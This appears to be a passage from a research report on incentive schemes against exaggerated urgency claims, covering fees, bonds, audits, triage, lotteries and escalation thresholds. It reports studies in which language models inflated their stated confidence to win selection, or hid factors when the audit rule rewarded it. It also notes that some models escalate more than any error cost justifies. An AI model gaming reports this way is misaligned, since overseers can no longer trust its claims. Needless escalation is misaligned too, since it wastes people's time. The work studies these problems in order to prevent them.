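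The price rises with the length of a job because a longer job delays others for longer. A 20-minute request that passed the same 12 people would delay them by four hours in total, so its price would be $120. An agent that had to pay this would have a reason to keep its requests short. The $30 in the example covers only the delay caused by moving ahead of others. An unflagged request also delays whoever arrives after it, so a complete set of prices would include a charge for ordinary requests.

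The right price depends on how many people are waiting and how much the delay costs each of them. When only two people are waiting, a 5-minute request costs them $5. If one of the 12 people is the shop with the broken checkout, the delay costs the shop $50, and the price rises to $77.50. A fixed fee of $30 would be too high when the queue is short and too low when someone in it has an urgent problem. People would tire of checking a changing price before every message, but an agent could easily read it from the tool it uses to send the flag.

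Somebody still has to estimate what an hour of waiting costs each person. If a company based the estimate on salaries, moving ahead of an executive in the queue would cost ten times as much as moving ahead of a clerk who earns a tenth of the pay, even if the clerk's problem were worse.

### Postage and refundable bonds

Most experiments with charges for attention have involved email. *Pricing Electronic Mail to Solve the Problem of Spam* (Kraut, Sunder and colleagues, 2005) reports two laboratory experiments with the same pattern as the postage results mentioned earlier. Senders became more selective, but recipients did not take payment as a sign of importance. A priority price might avoid this problem, because software can put paid requests first even if the people who read them ignore the price.

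Variable charges for use reduced communication more than a flat charge for access, according to a report by Kraut's group summarized in *An Economic Response to Unsolicited Communication* (Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash, 2006). A company that billed each department a yearly fee for the right to send flags would probably get little restraint, because each additional flag would be free.

Postage costs the same whether a message is useful or not. Loder and colleagues propose an "attention bond" to change this. The recipient sets an amount that a stranger must put at risk to get a message delivered, then reads the message and decides whether to keep the money. Suppose the bond is $2, and the recipient keeps it for 90% of trivial messages and 5% of useful ones. A trivial message costs its sender $1.80 on average, compared with 10 cents for a useful one. Senders usually know which kind they are sending,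 so the bond mainly discourages trivial messages.

The proposal is a theoretical model with no supporting experiment. It shows how the recipient's self-interest can distort the price. Suppose messages are worth anything from $0 to $10 to their senders, with every value equally likely, and reading a message costs the recipient an average of $2 more than the recipient gains from it. If the recipient always kept a $2 bond, senders would cover that loss and send 80% of their messages. To maximize their own gain, the recipient would instead charge $6. Senders would then send only 40%, holding back messages worth between $2 and $6 to them, even though a $2 bond would cover the recipient's average loss.

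A recipient may also keep bonds from the senders who can afford to lose the most, rather than from those who send the least useful messages. In the model, worse messages cost their senders more only if the gap between the two kinds of message in average value to the recipient is larger than the gap in the most a sender could gain from one. A support team that kept the bonds would be similarly tempted to keep one from a department with a real emergency. Someone other than the recipient should therefore decide which bonds to return, or the forfeited money should go to someone else.

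### Fines and checks for burglar alarms

Police forces have tried charges and other costs on a much larger scale. In the United States, between 94% and 99% of police responses to burglar alarms are to false alarms caused by user errors and faulty equipment, according to *Burglary reduction and improved police performance through private alarm response* (Blackstone, Hakim and Meehan, 2020). Alarm owners gain little from preventing false alarms because taxpayers bear most of the cost of a wasted visit.

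Fines are the usual remedy for false burglar alarms. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Responses to the Problem of False Burglar Alarms*, a guide for police, reports that false alarms sometimes fall after a city introduces fines but that the improvement generally fades. Owners usually pay nothing until their third or fourth false alarm, and some cities collect as little as 60% of what owners owe. The fines can also be expensive to administer. Dallas spent more than $650,000 on its program in 2004.

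Montgomery County, Maryland, is a counterexample. Its fees start at $25 for a second false alarm at a home and reach $1,000 for the fifteenth, according to Governing's *Police Verify Dangers First to Reduce False Alarms*. The rate at which alarms brought out the police fell by almost 80% between 1995 and 2012, according to the county's *False Alarm Reduction Program Annual Report for 2012*. An earlier county report noted that officers answered over 27,000 fewer alarm calls in 2008 than in 1994, although the number of registered alarm users had risen by 130%.

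The fees may not explain the whole drop. Schaenman, Horvath and Hatry (2012), in *Opportunities for Police Cost Savings Without Sacrificing Service Quality*, found reductions of about 60% in Montgomery County and Seattle, but both places also made owners register and alarm companies check alarms more carefully before calling the police. The study had no comparison group and didn't separate the effects of these measures. Seattle's fee of $115 was close to the $123 that a false alarm cost its police. This resembles the pricing rule described above, except that the fee left out the delay to other callers.

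Salt Lake City went further after its fines had only a modest effect. Since December 2000, its police have answered burglar alarms only after an eyewitness, usually a private guard, confirms suspicious activity. Under this rule, called verified response, the alarm's owner pays for the first check. The Salt Lake City Police Department's *Verified Response* puts the price of a guard service at about $5 a month, compared with the old fine of $100. Police responses to alarms fell from 9,439 in 2000 to 898 in 2001.

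Blackstone and colleagues compared the city with a weighted mix of similar cities without the rule, and estimated that the rule reduced police responses by 87%. According to the police guide, a drop of about 90% is typical, but of the eight cities for which Blackstone and colleagues give figures, only Salt Lake City, Milwaukee and Burien came close to or exceeded that. False alarms fell by 45% in Dallas after one year, and by only 7% to 24% in the four Colorado cities after two.

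About 99% of the remaining alarms in Salt Lake City were false, no better than before, apparently because the rule exempts robbery and panic alarms, which people set off themselves and which are also nearly always false. The rule freed 8,482 officer hours in its first year, but the police would have called it a failure if they had judged it by the precision of the alarms. The rule did not appear to encourage burglars. Burglaries stayed roughly flat over the following decade, according to Governing, and Blackstone and colleagues estimate that there were 26% fewer than there would have been without the rule.

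Exempting one category from a charge or check gives senders a reason to relabel their requests. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing advises cities to forbid alarm companies from classifying ordinary burglar alarms as "duress" alarms, which police answer without checking them first. A company that charged for "urgent" tickets but not for "security" tickets should expect agents to present more of their requests as security issues.

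### Flags that carry a trade-off

A flag can discourage false use without a fee if it gives the sender one advantage and takes away another. Internet engineers recently adopted a flag of this kind. Data crosses the internet in packets that queue at busy points. Earlier schemes let senders mark packets for priority, so every sender had a reason to want the mark, and networks had to restrict it or charge for it.

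*A Non-Queue-Building Per-Hop Behavior (NQB PHB) for Differentiated Services* (White, Fossati and Geib, 2026) defines a mark for "non-queue-building" traffic, meaning small, steady streams such as voice calls and updates in online games. These streams use at most about 1% of a typical connection. They cause little delay but often get stuck behind large downloads. Marked traffic goes into a separate queue, which gets no priority over the ordinary queue and no extra capacity. The separate queue is faster only because it stays short. It should hold no more than 10 milliseconds of traffic, while an ordinary queue can often hold 100 or more.

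A large download would gain little from the mark, because it would soon overfill the short queue. The network would then discard some of its packets or send them through the ordinary queue, and they might arrive out of order. The network can also check the mark, because the mark describes how the traffic behaves, not how important the sender thinks it is.

The trade-off isn't a complete defense. A mislabeled download that doesn't quite overfill the short queue gets the lower delay while slowing the other traffic in it, and some people may misuse the mark maliciously or by accident. White and colleagues therefore recommend that networks monitor how each stream behaves and move or discard traffic that doesn't belong in the short queue.

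A support team could copy this design with a separate queue for questions that take less than two minutes to answer. The team would alternate between the queues and send any question that took longer to the back of the ordinary queue. An agent would gain nothing by calling a large request small. But it could split the request into 30 small questions, so the team would need a limit for each principal, much as White and colleagues recommend limits on each user's total traffic. A short question isn't necessarily urgent, though, and the separate queue wouldn't help with an outage that takes three hours to fix.

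A better design might make urgent requests trade completeness for speed. A flagged request would get a response within minutes, but only a temporary one, such as restoring the last working version of the software. The full repair would wait in the ordinary queue. A shop with a broken checkout would quickly get most of what it needs, while someone who wants a redesigned sales report would get nothing useful. The design would fail where no temporary fix exists, or where an agent earns its score for any quick response, even a useless one.

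### When effort becomes free

Written requests used to require effort that nobody had to impose, because a careful letter took time to write. AI has removed much of that effort. Job applications provide the best evidence of the effects.

Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, studied Freelancer.com, a website where workers compete for short jobs by naming a price and writing a brief proposal. They collected about 2.7 million applications for 61,000 coding jobs between 2021 and 2024, before and after the release of ChatGPT. They used a language model to score how closely each proposal addressed the job, and click records to measure how long the worker spent on the proposal.

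Before ChatGPT, employers on a freelance job website valued tailored proposals. A tailoring score one standard deviation higher improved a worker's chance of being hired as much as a bid $26 lower, in a market where bids ranged from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason for this preference, because workers who put in more effort wrote more tailored proposals and were more likely to complete the job. After AI tools spread, employers placed much less value on tailoring, and it no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job. Among proposals written with the website's own AI tool, the more tailored ones had, if anything, taken less effort.

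The average proposal also grew from 89 words to 111, while the average time spent on one fell from 1.47 minutes to 1.08. Each job attracted about 63 applications on average, up from 29.

Galdin and Silbert then used a model of the market to estimate what would happen if written proposals lost all their value as signals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth by ability 19% less often and those in the bottom fifth 14% more often.

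Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied the website's AI tool, which became available in April 2023 to workers on certain paid plans. They compared workers with and without access, using more than five million applications from eight months around the launch. Workers who used the tool wrote letters that matched the job description more closely, by 1.31 standard deviations. Workers whose letters had been the least tailored gained the most, so the tool narrowed the differences that employers had relied on.

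The correlation between a tailored letter and a reply from the employer fell by about 52%. It fell even for letters written without the tool, because employers couldn't tell which letters those were, so workers who still wrote their own applications lost some of the credit for doing so. Employers instead gave more weight to a worker's record on the website, whose correlation with replies rose by 22%. That record may be a poor substitute, because Galdin and Silbert estimate that such visible characteristics account for only about 3% of the differences in ability, and newcomers have no record.

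Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, wages or completed jobs, a less alarming result than the simulation's. But their data end five months after the launch, and employers can hire the same number of people while choosing less able ones.

The same change probably affects requests for urgent help. Many support forms require a written justification for high priority, partly to discourage people whose problem isn't worth the trouble of writing one. An agent can produce 500 careful-looking words in seconds for any request, so the length and polish of a justification no longer show that its sender thought the matter important. Reading hasn't sped up to match. At 250 words a minute, 20 such justifications take 40 minutes. Receivers may also put less trust in people who write their own, as happened with the workers who wrote applications without the tool.

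A justification can still contain useful facts, such as which system failed, when, and how many customers the failure affects. A short form with a field for each of those three facts would keep them without making the reader go through the rest.

### What counts as a cost to an agent

A human employee dislikes filling out forms and may be embarrassed to bother a colleague at night. An agent may write as though it had similar reluctance, but that may not restrain it. A charge affects an agent's choices only if the agent's training, instructions or limits make it do so. If the charge appears on a department's monthly bill and the agent never sees it, the agent will keep marking messages urgent until a person notices and changes its instructions. Even a large bill may change nothing if the person who pays it isn't the one who configured the agent.

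A team could instead show the agent the price before each flag and tell it to weigh that price against the harm of waiting. The accuracy score had a restraining effect in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which gives some reason to expect that showing the price would help, though an agent may respond differently to a charge to its employer's account than to a score.

Some proposals make the sender's computer solve a difficult calculation before it can deliver a message. Loder and colleagues point out that spammers can get around this by using hijacked computers. A more basic objection applies to priority flags. A calculation that takes ten minutes delays every flagged request by ten minutes, which hurts urgent requests the most and so discourages the senders who should use the flag.

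Requiring senders to spend effort on a flag is also wasteful, because nobody receives what they give up. If each of the team's five urgent senders spends 2 points of effort to send a flag, the 65 points a day that honest flags produce shrink to 55. If each spends 8, only 25 are left. The flags would then be perfectly accurate, but the senders would be worse off as a group than if everyone flagged everything, which produces 29 points. If the senders instead pay a fee that someone else receives, the total stays at 65.

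Sharing the fees among departments in fixed proportions avoids two problems, provided that no department's share depends on how many flags it sends. If the fees went to the people who were delayed, which seems fair and would give each of the 12 people in the $30 example $2.50, an agent could file pointless requests and collect a payment each time someone passed them. If a support team kept the fees, it would have a reason to set them too high, like the recipient in the model of attention bonds.

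Prices also favor departments with more money. A sales team with a large budget may pay $30 to get a slide deck formatted sooner, while a small payroll office may hesitate to pay the same amount when salaries are about to go out late. Money gave workers a milder advantage on Freelancer.com, where those who paid $8.95 a month could make up to 100 bids, compared with six for those who paid nothing. A company can offset the advantage of larger budgets by giving departments an internal currency that they can spend only on priority, but the price then becomes a form of signal budget.

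A fee can also discourage warnings that would help other people. If a shared system fails and 50 teams lose $10 each, a $30 flag benefits the company as a whole, but no single team has a reason to pay for it. Blackstone and colleagues similarly argue that a police response to a real alarm benefits the whole neighborhood, while a response to a false one serves only the alarm's owner. This is a reason to refund the fee whenever the emergency turns out to be real, as long as someone checks that it was.

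## Checking claims of urgency

Refunding the fee for real emergencies requires someone to check which emergencies were real. Such checks can limit exaggeration even without a fee, because they use facts about the request, such as how many customers cannot log in. The simplest arrangement is not to let the sender decide how urgent a request is.

### Priority set by someone else

In a hospital emergency department, patients describe their symptoms, but a nurse decides who goes first. Although patients may want a higher priority, the nurse gains nothing by giving them one. Most US departments use the Emergency Severity Index, which has five levels from I (most urgent) to V. The nurse considers vital signs and how many kinds of resources, such as blood tests or scans, the patient is likely to need.

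Nurses still make many mistakes. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) compared nurses' ratings with the care patients then received in 5.3 million visits to 21 hospitals in Northern California. A rating counted as too high if, for instance, a patient at level II or III used fewer than two kinds of resource. It counted as too low if a patient at level III needed one of the most critical treatments. By these definitions, nurses rated 28.9% of visits too urgent and 3.3% not urgent enough. The second figure is small partly because few patients were critically ill. Nurses identified only 66% of those who were.

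Much of the overrating was mild. In about 7% of all visits, a patient at level II or III went home without needing the listed resources. But the hospitals applied the same scale differently. Their rates of underrating varied threefold, and their rates of overrating varied 2.5-fold. A high rate of inflated labels is therefore weak evidence of self-interest, since raters with no stake can produce it too.

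Smaller studies have measured how well raters agree, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. In *Validity and Reliability of the Emergency Severity Index in a Spanish Hospital*, agreement among nurses was 0.94 across 240 cases. The nurses identified 89% of urgent cases, and 68% of the cases they called urgent were urgent. In *Accuracy of the Emergency Department Triage System using the Emergency Severity Index*, agreement between nurses and an expert physician was 0.70. In *Inter-rater agreement of the triagesystem RETTS-HEV* (Nissen, Kirkegaard and colleagues, 2013), pairs of Danish nurses rated 146 patients at the same time without seeing each other's answers. They used a different triage scale and had no training before the study, and their agreement was 0.60.

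IT support teams often divide the decision, as described earlier. This example combines the sender's claimed urgency with the technician's rating of impact.

| Impact, set by the technician | Sender claims low urgency | Sender claims medium urgency | Sender claims high urgency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | P5 | P4 | P3 |
| Medium | P4 | P3 | P2 |
| High | P3 | P2 | P1 |

A sender with a trivial request can raise it from P5 to P3 but no further. If every sender claims high urgency, the technician's rating still separates the requests into three levels. But the table works only as well as that rating. About half of the duplicate bug reports discussed earlier had inconsistent severity labels, which suggests that technical ratings can be unreliable. The technician may also lack facts that only the sender has, such as when the accounts are due.

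Independent rating also takes time. Rating 100 requests a day at two minutes each would take more than three hours. A team that can't spare that time can let senders set their own priority, then check only some of their claims.

### Audits and penalties

An audit checks afterward whether a request deserved its flag. If overstating urgency gains a sender 1 point and the team audits 10% of claims, a liar is penalized one time in ten, so the penalty must exceed 10 points for lying to lose points on average. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses the same formula for people who apply for benefits or credit, with the value of a lie equal to the gain minus the chance of an audit times the penalty.

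The penalty can be slightly smaller if the team also takes back what the liar gained. *Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) analyzes this case. The liar keeps the 1 point nine times in ten, so a penalty above 9 is enough. In both cases, the required penalty depends on the chance of detection. If auditors recognize only half of the false claims they examine, the required penalties roughly double, to 20 if the liar keeps the gain and 19 if the team takes it back.

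Das and colleagues give two real penalties for comparison. China fines unlicensed exporters between five and ten times their illicit turnover. By the formula, if an exporter would otherwise keep the whole turnover, the fine deters them only when the chance of detection is above 20% for the smallest fine or 10% for the largest. In Virginia, drivers who evade a toll owe the toll plus a fee of up to $100. With the full fee, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter evasion of a $5 toll.

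When there are several levels, the team should audit the higher ones more often. In this example, every false claim carries a penalty of 10.

| Claimed level | Value to the sender | Audit rate needed to keep every sender honest |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | 4 | above 30% |
| P2 | 3 | above 20% |
| P3 | 2 | above 10% |
| P4 | 1 | none |

If the team can manage audit rates of only 25%, 15% and 5%, any lie is worth 1.5 points on average. Senders with P4 requests will then lie, because honesty gets them only 1 point, while those with P3 requests or above will stay honest. Das and colleagues prove that there is always such a threshold in their model, with everyone below it lying and everyone above it telling the truth. They also find that, under their assumptions, the team does no better by adjusting its audit rates after seeing the week's claims.

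These calculations assume that senders know whether their requests are urgent. Deterring unsure senders may take a much larger penalty. Suppose prompt handling is worth 10 points for an urgent request and 1 for a routine one, and unflagged requests never get it. If 10% of flags are audited and the penalty is 11 points, a sender does best to flag any request with more than about a 1% chance of being urgent. Deterring flags on requests with less than a 25% chance would take a penalty of about 43 points.

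Large penalties can also discourage true claims, because auditors make mistakes. Das and colleagues rule this out by assuming that audits never penalize an honest report. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) study noisy checks in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. In their setting, a language model reports how much each part of its input influenced its answer, and a verifier tests the report by changing some parts and seeing whether the answer changes. Because the verifier tries only a few changes, even an honest report can lose points when checked. If the verifier focuses on the parts reported as important, the model can avoid these losses by reporting that nothing was important.

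One remedy is to make some checks regardless of what the sender reports. For priority flags, this means auditing a few unflagged requests as well as flagged ones. Senders then can't avoid audits by not flagging their requests, and the team can estimate how many emergencies nobody flagged.

### Checks before help arrives

If the team checks a claim of urgency before helping, an agent that lied doesn't get the help, and the team may need no further penalty. *Optimal Allocation with Costly Verification* (Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman, 2014) works out the best way to check first when several people want one thing, nobody can pay for it, and each check uses resources.

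Their rule names one favored candidate and a threshold in advance, and subtracts the cost of checking from each claimed value. If no other candidate's net claim is above the threshold, the favored candidate gets the prize without a check. Otherwise, the organization checks the candidate with the highest net claim, who gets the prize only if the claim is true. For example, suppose one engineer is free tonight and the payments team gets help by default. The engineer works for payments unless another department reports a serious enough problem, in which case someone verifies the most serious report first.

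Under this rule, no one can gain by lying. Another department can get the engineer only with a claim that the organization will check. If all the other departments' claims are low, the payments team gets the engineer whatever it says. If any of them is high, the payments team can get the engineer only with a claim that the organization checks.

The threshold rises with the effort a check takes. If values are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and a check takes effort equivalent to 0.02 on that scale, another department's claim must exceed 0.2 to trigger a check. If the effort is 0.08, the claim must exceed 0.4, and at 0.5 or more the organization never checks anyone. The rule accepts some mistakes among small claims to save effort. It works best when the favored department's needs are usually high, vary little or are hard to verify, so the choice need not reflect status.

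A team that can handle 20 requests would need more than one default recipient. *Optimal allocations with capacity constrained verification* (2024) describes a later result by the same economists that extends the rule to several prizes and several favored candidates. Neither version includes the delay that a check causes. If verifying an outage takes ten minutes, every true report waits ten minutes, so this approach suits emergencies that a team can confirm quickly, for example by trying to log in.

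When a claim can be checked only after help has begun, the team can take back only part of the benefit. An engineer who discovers halfway through a job that it was routine can stop, but the sender has already had some help. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk (2017), in *Optimal Allocation with Ex-post Verification and Limited Penalties*, show that choosing the highest claim fails in this situation. Someone with a low value would almost never win honestly, so they gain by lying even if they keep only part of the prize. Once those people claim the maximum, everyone else has to do the same, and the prize goes to a random claimant.

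With many candidates, the best rule sets a single bar. The shortlist includes everyone who claims to be above it and a random selection of those below it, and a lottery picks the winner. People below the bar need a chance of winning because otherwise they would gain nothing by being honest. The stronger the penalty for lying, the more the organization can favor those who need the prize most. If a caught liar loses 40% of the prize's value, an honest candidate below the bar must have at least 60% of the chance of one above it, but only 10% if the liar loses 90%.

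### Lotteries near the cut-off

A lottery can also help when nobody checks claims but exaggeration takes effort. Suppose a team ranks 100 requests by claimed urgency and promptly handles only the top 20. Moving from 21st to 20th place raises a sender's chance of prompt help from zero to 100%, so senders near the cutoff have a strong reason to exaggerate slightly.

Li and Qiu (2026), in *Allocating Resources under Strategic Misrepresentation*, study an organizer who wants to help the most deserving people but also cares about the effort they waste on exaggeration. When there are many participants and enough places for a sizable share of them, the organizer does best to allocate by lottery among claims around the cut-off, giving stronger claims a better chance but no certainty. For example, the team could handle the top 15 requests and fill its last five places by lottery from the next ten,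 with chances that fall from 95% to 5%, so that moving up one rank in that group adds 10 percentage points.

This occasionally passes over a slightly more urgent request, but the requests near the line are similar, so little is lost. People in the middle no longer gain enough from exaggerating to justify the effort, and those just above them need less effort to stay ahead. Li and Qiu also find that, for any group of claims, the organizer does best either to remove the reason to exaggerate entirely or to rank strictly and accept the wasted effort.

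The result depends on exaggeration having a downside for the agent. In the model, a request's chance of selection can rise with its claimed urgency only as steeply as that downside does. If an agent can claim any level of urgency without consequence, the only lottery that removes its reason to lie gives every request the same chance. Audits with penalties could supply the missing downside.

### Why an accuracy score is not enough

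Another approach scores each sender's past claims. The sender states a probability that its request is urgent, and someone later determines whether it was. The sender then loses points equal to the square of the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 for "urgent" and 0 for "not urgent". If the sender's only goal is to minimize its expected loss, its best strategy is to state the probability it actually believes.

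Scoring senders on accuracy does not always stop exaggeration when there is a cut-off for selection. In an experiment by Zhou and colleagues, models raised their stated confidence when it won them a place, and an accuracy score reduced the exaggeration without ending it. Their explanation is that overstating a probability by d reduces the sender's reward by ηd² on average, where η is the weight on accuracy. If the extra d carries the sender over the cut-off and selection is worth b, the sender gains by exaggerating whenever b exceeds ηd². With η = 1, d = 0.1 and b = 0.05, the sender loses 0.01 in accuracy and gains 0.05 from selection.

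At those values of η and b, every sender less than about 0.22 below the cut-off gains by crossing it. Raising η narrows this band but cannot eliminate it. Deterring a sender 0.1 below the cut-off requires an η of at least 5, and deterring one 0.01 below requires at least 500.

### Audited Pivot Scoring

Zhou and colleagues propose the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, which adds several payments to the accuracy score so that honesty is an agent's best strategy even near the cut-off. For example, two agents compete for one place. Agent A believes its material has a 40% chance of being relevant, and agent B has stated 50% for its own. Selection is worth 1 point, η is 1, and the accuracy score is 1 minus the squared difference. The table compares A's average payoff if it tells the truth with its average payoff if it claims 60%.

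| Part of A's payoff | States 40%, not selected | States 60%, selected |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of selection | 0 | +1 |
| Cancellation of that benefit | 0 | −1 |
| Charge for displacing B | 0 | −0.50 |
| Credit for audited value | 0 | +0.40 |
| Accuracy score | +0.76 | +0.72 |
| Total | 0.76 | 0.62 |

The first payment cancels the benefit of being selected. The system subtracts what it estimates the place is worth to the agent, which removes the sudden jump at the cut-off.

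Agent A then pays what economists call a pivot charge for displacing others. The charge is the value the other agents' reports would have had without A, minus their value with A present. Without A, the place would have gone to B, which stated a 50% chance, so A pays 0.50.

In return, the agent receives credit for the value that an audit confirms. A gets 1 point if its material proves relevant, for an average of 0.40 points. With both the charge and the credit, A gains from taking the place only if its material is more likely than B's to be relevant. If A had really believed its material had a 60% chance of being relevant, it would have expected to gain 0.10 points by taking the place.

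The accuracy score makes an agent's payoff depend on the exact probability it states. Without it, any probability that led to the same selection would give the agent the same payoff, so a bottom-ranked agent could say 5% or 35%.

The system audits only some reports, at a rate it fixes before anyone reports, and it can also audit agents that it did not select. It divides each audited credit and score by the audit rate to keep the average payoff the same. At a rate of 30%, the default in the experiments, an audited agent receives about 3.3 times the ordinary amount, and an unaudited agent receives nothing for value or accuracy.

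### Tests of the mechanism

A simpler scheme, compensated proper scoring, keeps only the cancellation and the accuracy score. In the example, A would still lose points by exaggerating, but 0.04 instead of 0.14. Zhou and colleagues tested both schemes on 200 web search queries, using the payoff-listing tool described earlier and letting the models choose what to report.

| Payoff rule | Average gap from original confidence | Eligible agents that crossed the cut-off | Same selection as with original confidence |
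|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy score alone | 0.325 | 75.3% | 0% |
| Compensated scoring | 0.007 | 2.1% | 92.5% |
| Audited Pivot Scoring | 0.014 | 0.8% | 85.5% |

Both schemes nearly eliminated the exaggeration, so most of the improvement appears to come from canceling the benefit of selection. The simpler scheme matched the original selection 7 percentage points more often (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 12.5), so a team that mainly wants the right requests at the front would have reason to prefer it. The models also picked the report with the highest payoff more often under the simpler scheme (93.7% compared with 86.7%).

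The test was easy because the models received their original confidence and a list of payoffs, and only had to find the largest number. The test shows that they can follow honest incentives when software does the calculation, but an agent at work would rarely have such a list.

The pivot charge and audited credit nearly double the average loss from a lie that changes the selection, so they may be more useful when agents calculate payoffs imprecisely. In a simulation where an optimizer made the choices, Zhou and colleagues added random errors to the payoffs. The simpler scheme led to the wrong selection in 18.6% of cases, compared with 11.2% for the full mechanism.

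An optimizer also chose the reports in the earlier test on 50 database faults. The selected pair met the benchmark's standard for success in 62.7% of cases with an accuracy score alone and in 90.7% with Audited Pivot Scoring. The gain was largest for faults with two causes. But the optimizer also chose honest reports under compensated scoring, and the selected pairs were the same, so this test gives no reason to prefer Audited Pivot Scoring, which is more complex.

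### Limits of payoff schemes

Sparse audits make the payments vary more. At an audit rate of 10%, each audited amount is ten times as large as with full audits. The variance of payments was 15 times as high in the search test and 30 times as high in the database test. In more than half of the rounds, the system audited none of the six agents. Honesty is still the better strategy on average, but an agent that learns from only a few rounds might conclude otherwise.

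The scheme also requires knowing how much selection is worth to the agent. When the estimate was off by 5%, the full mechanism reproduced the original selection only 46.5% of the time, and compensated scoring did so about 15% of the time. Workplace estimates would probably be off by much more, because a system can count the hours that a flag saves but cannot detect that a manager praises whichever assistant gets the quickest answers.

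Zhou and colleagues leave collusion for future work. In the example, A's charge depends on what B reports. If the same principal runs both agents and B reports zero, A can take the place without any charge. A third agent with an honest claim of 30% would reduce the saving but not remove it. Treating all of a principal's agents as one sender would help, as it does with signal budgets.

The proof also assumes that each agent has a fixed set of requests to file. In a real queue, an agent could file extra requests to earn accuracy points, since a request that is certain to be trivial scores the full 1 point if the agent states an urgency of zero. The team could subtract 1 from every score so that a perfect prediction earns nothing. But agents would then lose points on average for every uncertain request, and some might stop reporting problems they were unsure about.

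It's also unclear how these payments would affect a language model. Like the priority fees discussed earlier, they matter only if its training or instructions make it weigh them. Zhang and colleagues gave five commercial models a single choice with the payoffs spelled out, and when the audit rule changed, the models almost always switched between hiding factors and reporting honestly. Models can therefore respond to stated incentives, but the theorem assumes an agent that maximizes its points, and an agent instructed to put its own task first may not.

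### Track records

A team can use audits without payments by recording how often each sender's flags were justified and giving more weight to flags from senders who have usually been right. One way to give new senders a starting value is to treat them as if they had already sent three flags, one of them justified, for an estimated precision of 33%. After ten real flags, a sender with nine justified ones has an estimate of 10/13, or 77%, and a sender with one has 2/13, or 15%. The team then handles flagged requests from the senders with the highest estimates first. The estimates change gradually, so a single mistake doesn't ruin a sender's standing.

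Precision is an imperfect measure of honesty. A department whose requests are often urgent will have a good record even if it flags everything, while a careful department with few emergencies may look unreliable. Senders can also protect their records by flagging only the most obvious cases. If a sender has one request that is certain to be urgent and another with a 40% chance of being urgent, flagging only the first keeps its precision at 100%. The audits of unflagged requests described earlier would reveal some of the urgent requests it didn't flag.

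New identities undermine records more directly, because the sender with an estimate of 15% gains by returning under another name and starting again at 33%. Starting newcomers at the lowest estimate removes this advantage, but then a new employee's first real emergency waits behind everyone else's. It is better to attach the record to the principal, as with signal budgets. The team should also give recent flags more weight and audit more often after a model update.

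Averted emergencies are the hardest cases to judge. Suppose an agent warns at 2 p.m. that a disk will be full by 6 p.m., an engineer clears space at 4 p.m., and nothing fails. An auditor who looks only for damage will record a false alarm. Any penalty for false alarms would then apply to the most useful warnings, those that arrive early enough to prevent harm, and agents might learn to wait until something breaks.

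Emergency departments partly avoid this problem. Sax and colleagues judged urgency by the treatment a patient needed, so someone who recovered after a lifesaving treatment still counted as urgent. Clinicians who reviewed 200 records agreed with the method's classification for 96% of them, although the method missed some complications, such as severe pain. A support team could likewise judge urgency by what the engineer had to do and how soon.

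This method has its own weakness, because a flag can influence the response that later seems to justify it. A doctor may order more tests for a patient whom the nurse rated as urgent, and an engineer may restart a flagged server as a precaution. The team could instead show a reviewer only what the sender knew when it raised the flag, without the outcome or the original priority. For the full disk, the reviewer would see how fast it was filling and how much space remained at 2 p.m., and could calculate whether 6 p.m. was a reasonable estimate.

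## Training agents to report urgency accurately

Budgets, prices and audits restrain agents from outside. They would be less necessary if training taught agents to judge when their work needs a person's attention and to report this accurately.

An agent first needs a rule for when to escalate a decision to a person instead of acting on its own judgment. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives one. Escalating always takes some of the person's time, a loss of c. Acting causes no loss if the agent is right and a larger loss, w, if it is wrong. If the agent's chance of being right is p, the average loss from acting is (1 − p)w. The agent should therefore escalate whenever p is below 1 − c/w.

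If the penalty for an error is four times the penalty for an escalation, an agent should act only when its chance of being right is above 75%. At 70%, the expected penalty for acting is 1.2 times that of escalating, so the agent should ask. At 80%, it is 0.8 times, so the agent should act. Unlike the earlier blame formula, which penalized the sender only for false flags, this one penalizes every escalation, because even a justified one takes up someone's time.

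The same reasoning applies to priority flags. If leaving an urgent request unflagged does four times as much harm as sending a flag, an agent should flag any request with more than a 25% chance of being urgent.

The rule works only if the agent's estimate of p is accurate. An agent that overestimates its chances by 10 percentage points will act on some cases where its real chance is 65%, and acting on those causes an average loss equal to 1.4 escalations. An agent that underestimates by 10 points will ask for help with cases it had almost an 85% chance of getting right. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that the average loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction.

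### Thresholds of eight models

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested two models from each of four families on records of human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve a loan, whether readers would label a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films someone would rate higher. Each case came with a hint about how predictable it was. In the loan task, for example, a hint was that lenders had approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. After making a prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate.

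All eight models escalated less often when the hint indicated higher accuracy, but their thresholds differed greatly. The table shows the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time, estimated from a line fitted to its choices. The last column, calculated by applying the formula in reverse, shows how bad an error would have to be, relative to an escalation, for that threshold to be right.

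| Model | Implied threshold | Error cost that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 escalations |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11.1 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | above 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | above 100% | none |

A threshold above 100% means the fitted line predicts escalation more than half the time even when the model is certain to be right. No penalty for errors could justify that. The other thresholds are not mistakes in themselves, because the researchers had not yet told the models how bad errors or escalations were. But a company that replaced GPT-5-mini with GPT-5-nano might see far more escalations even if the work stayed the same.

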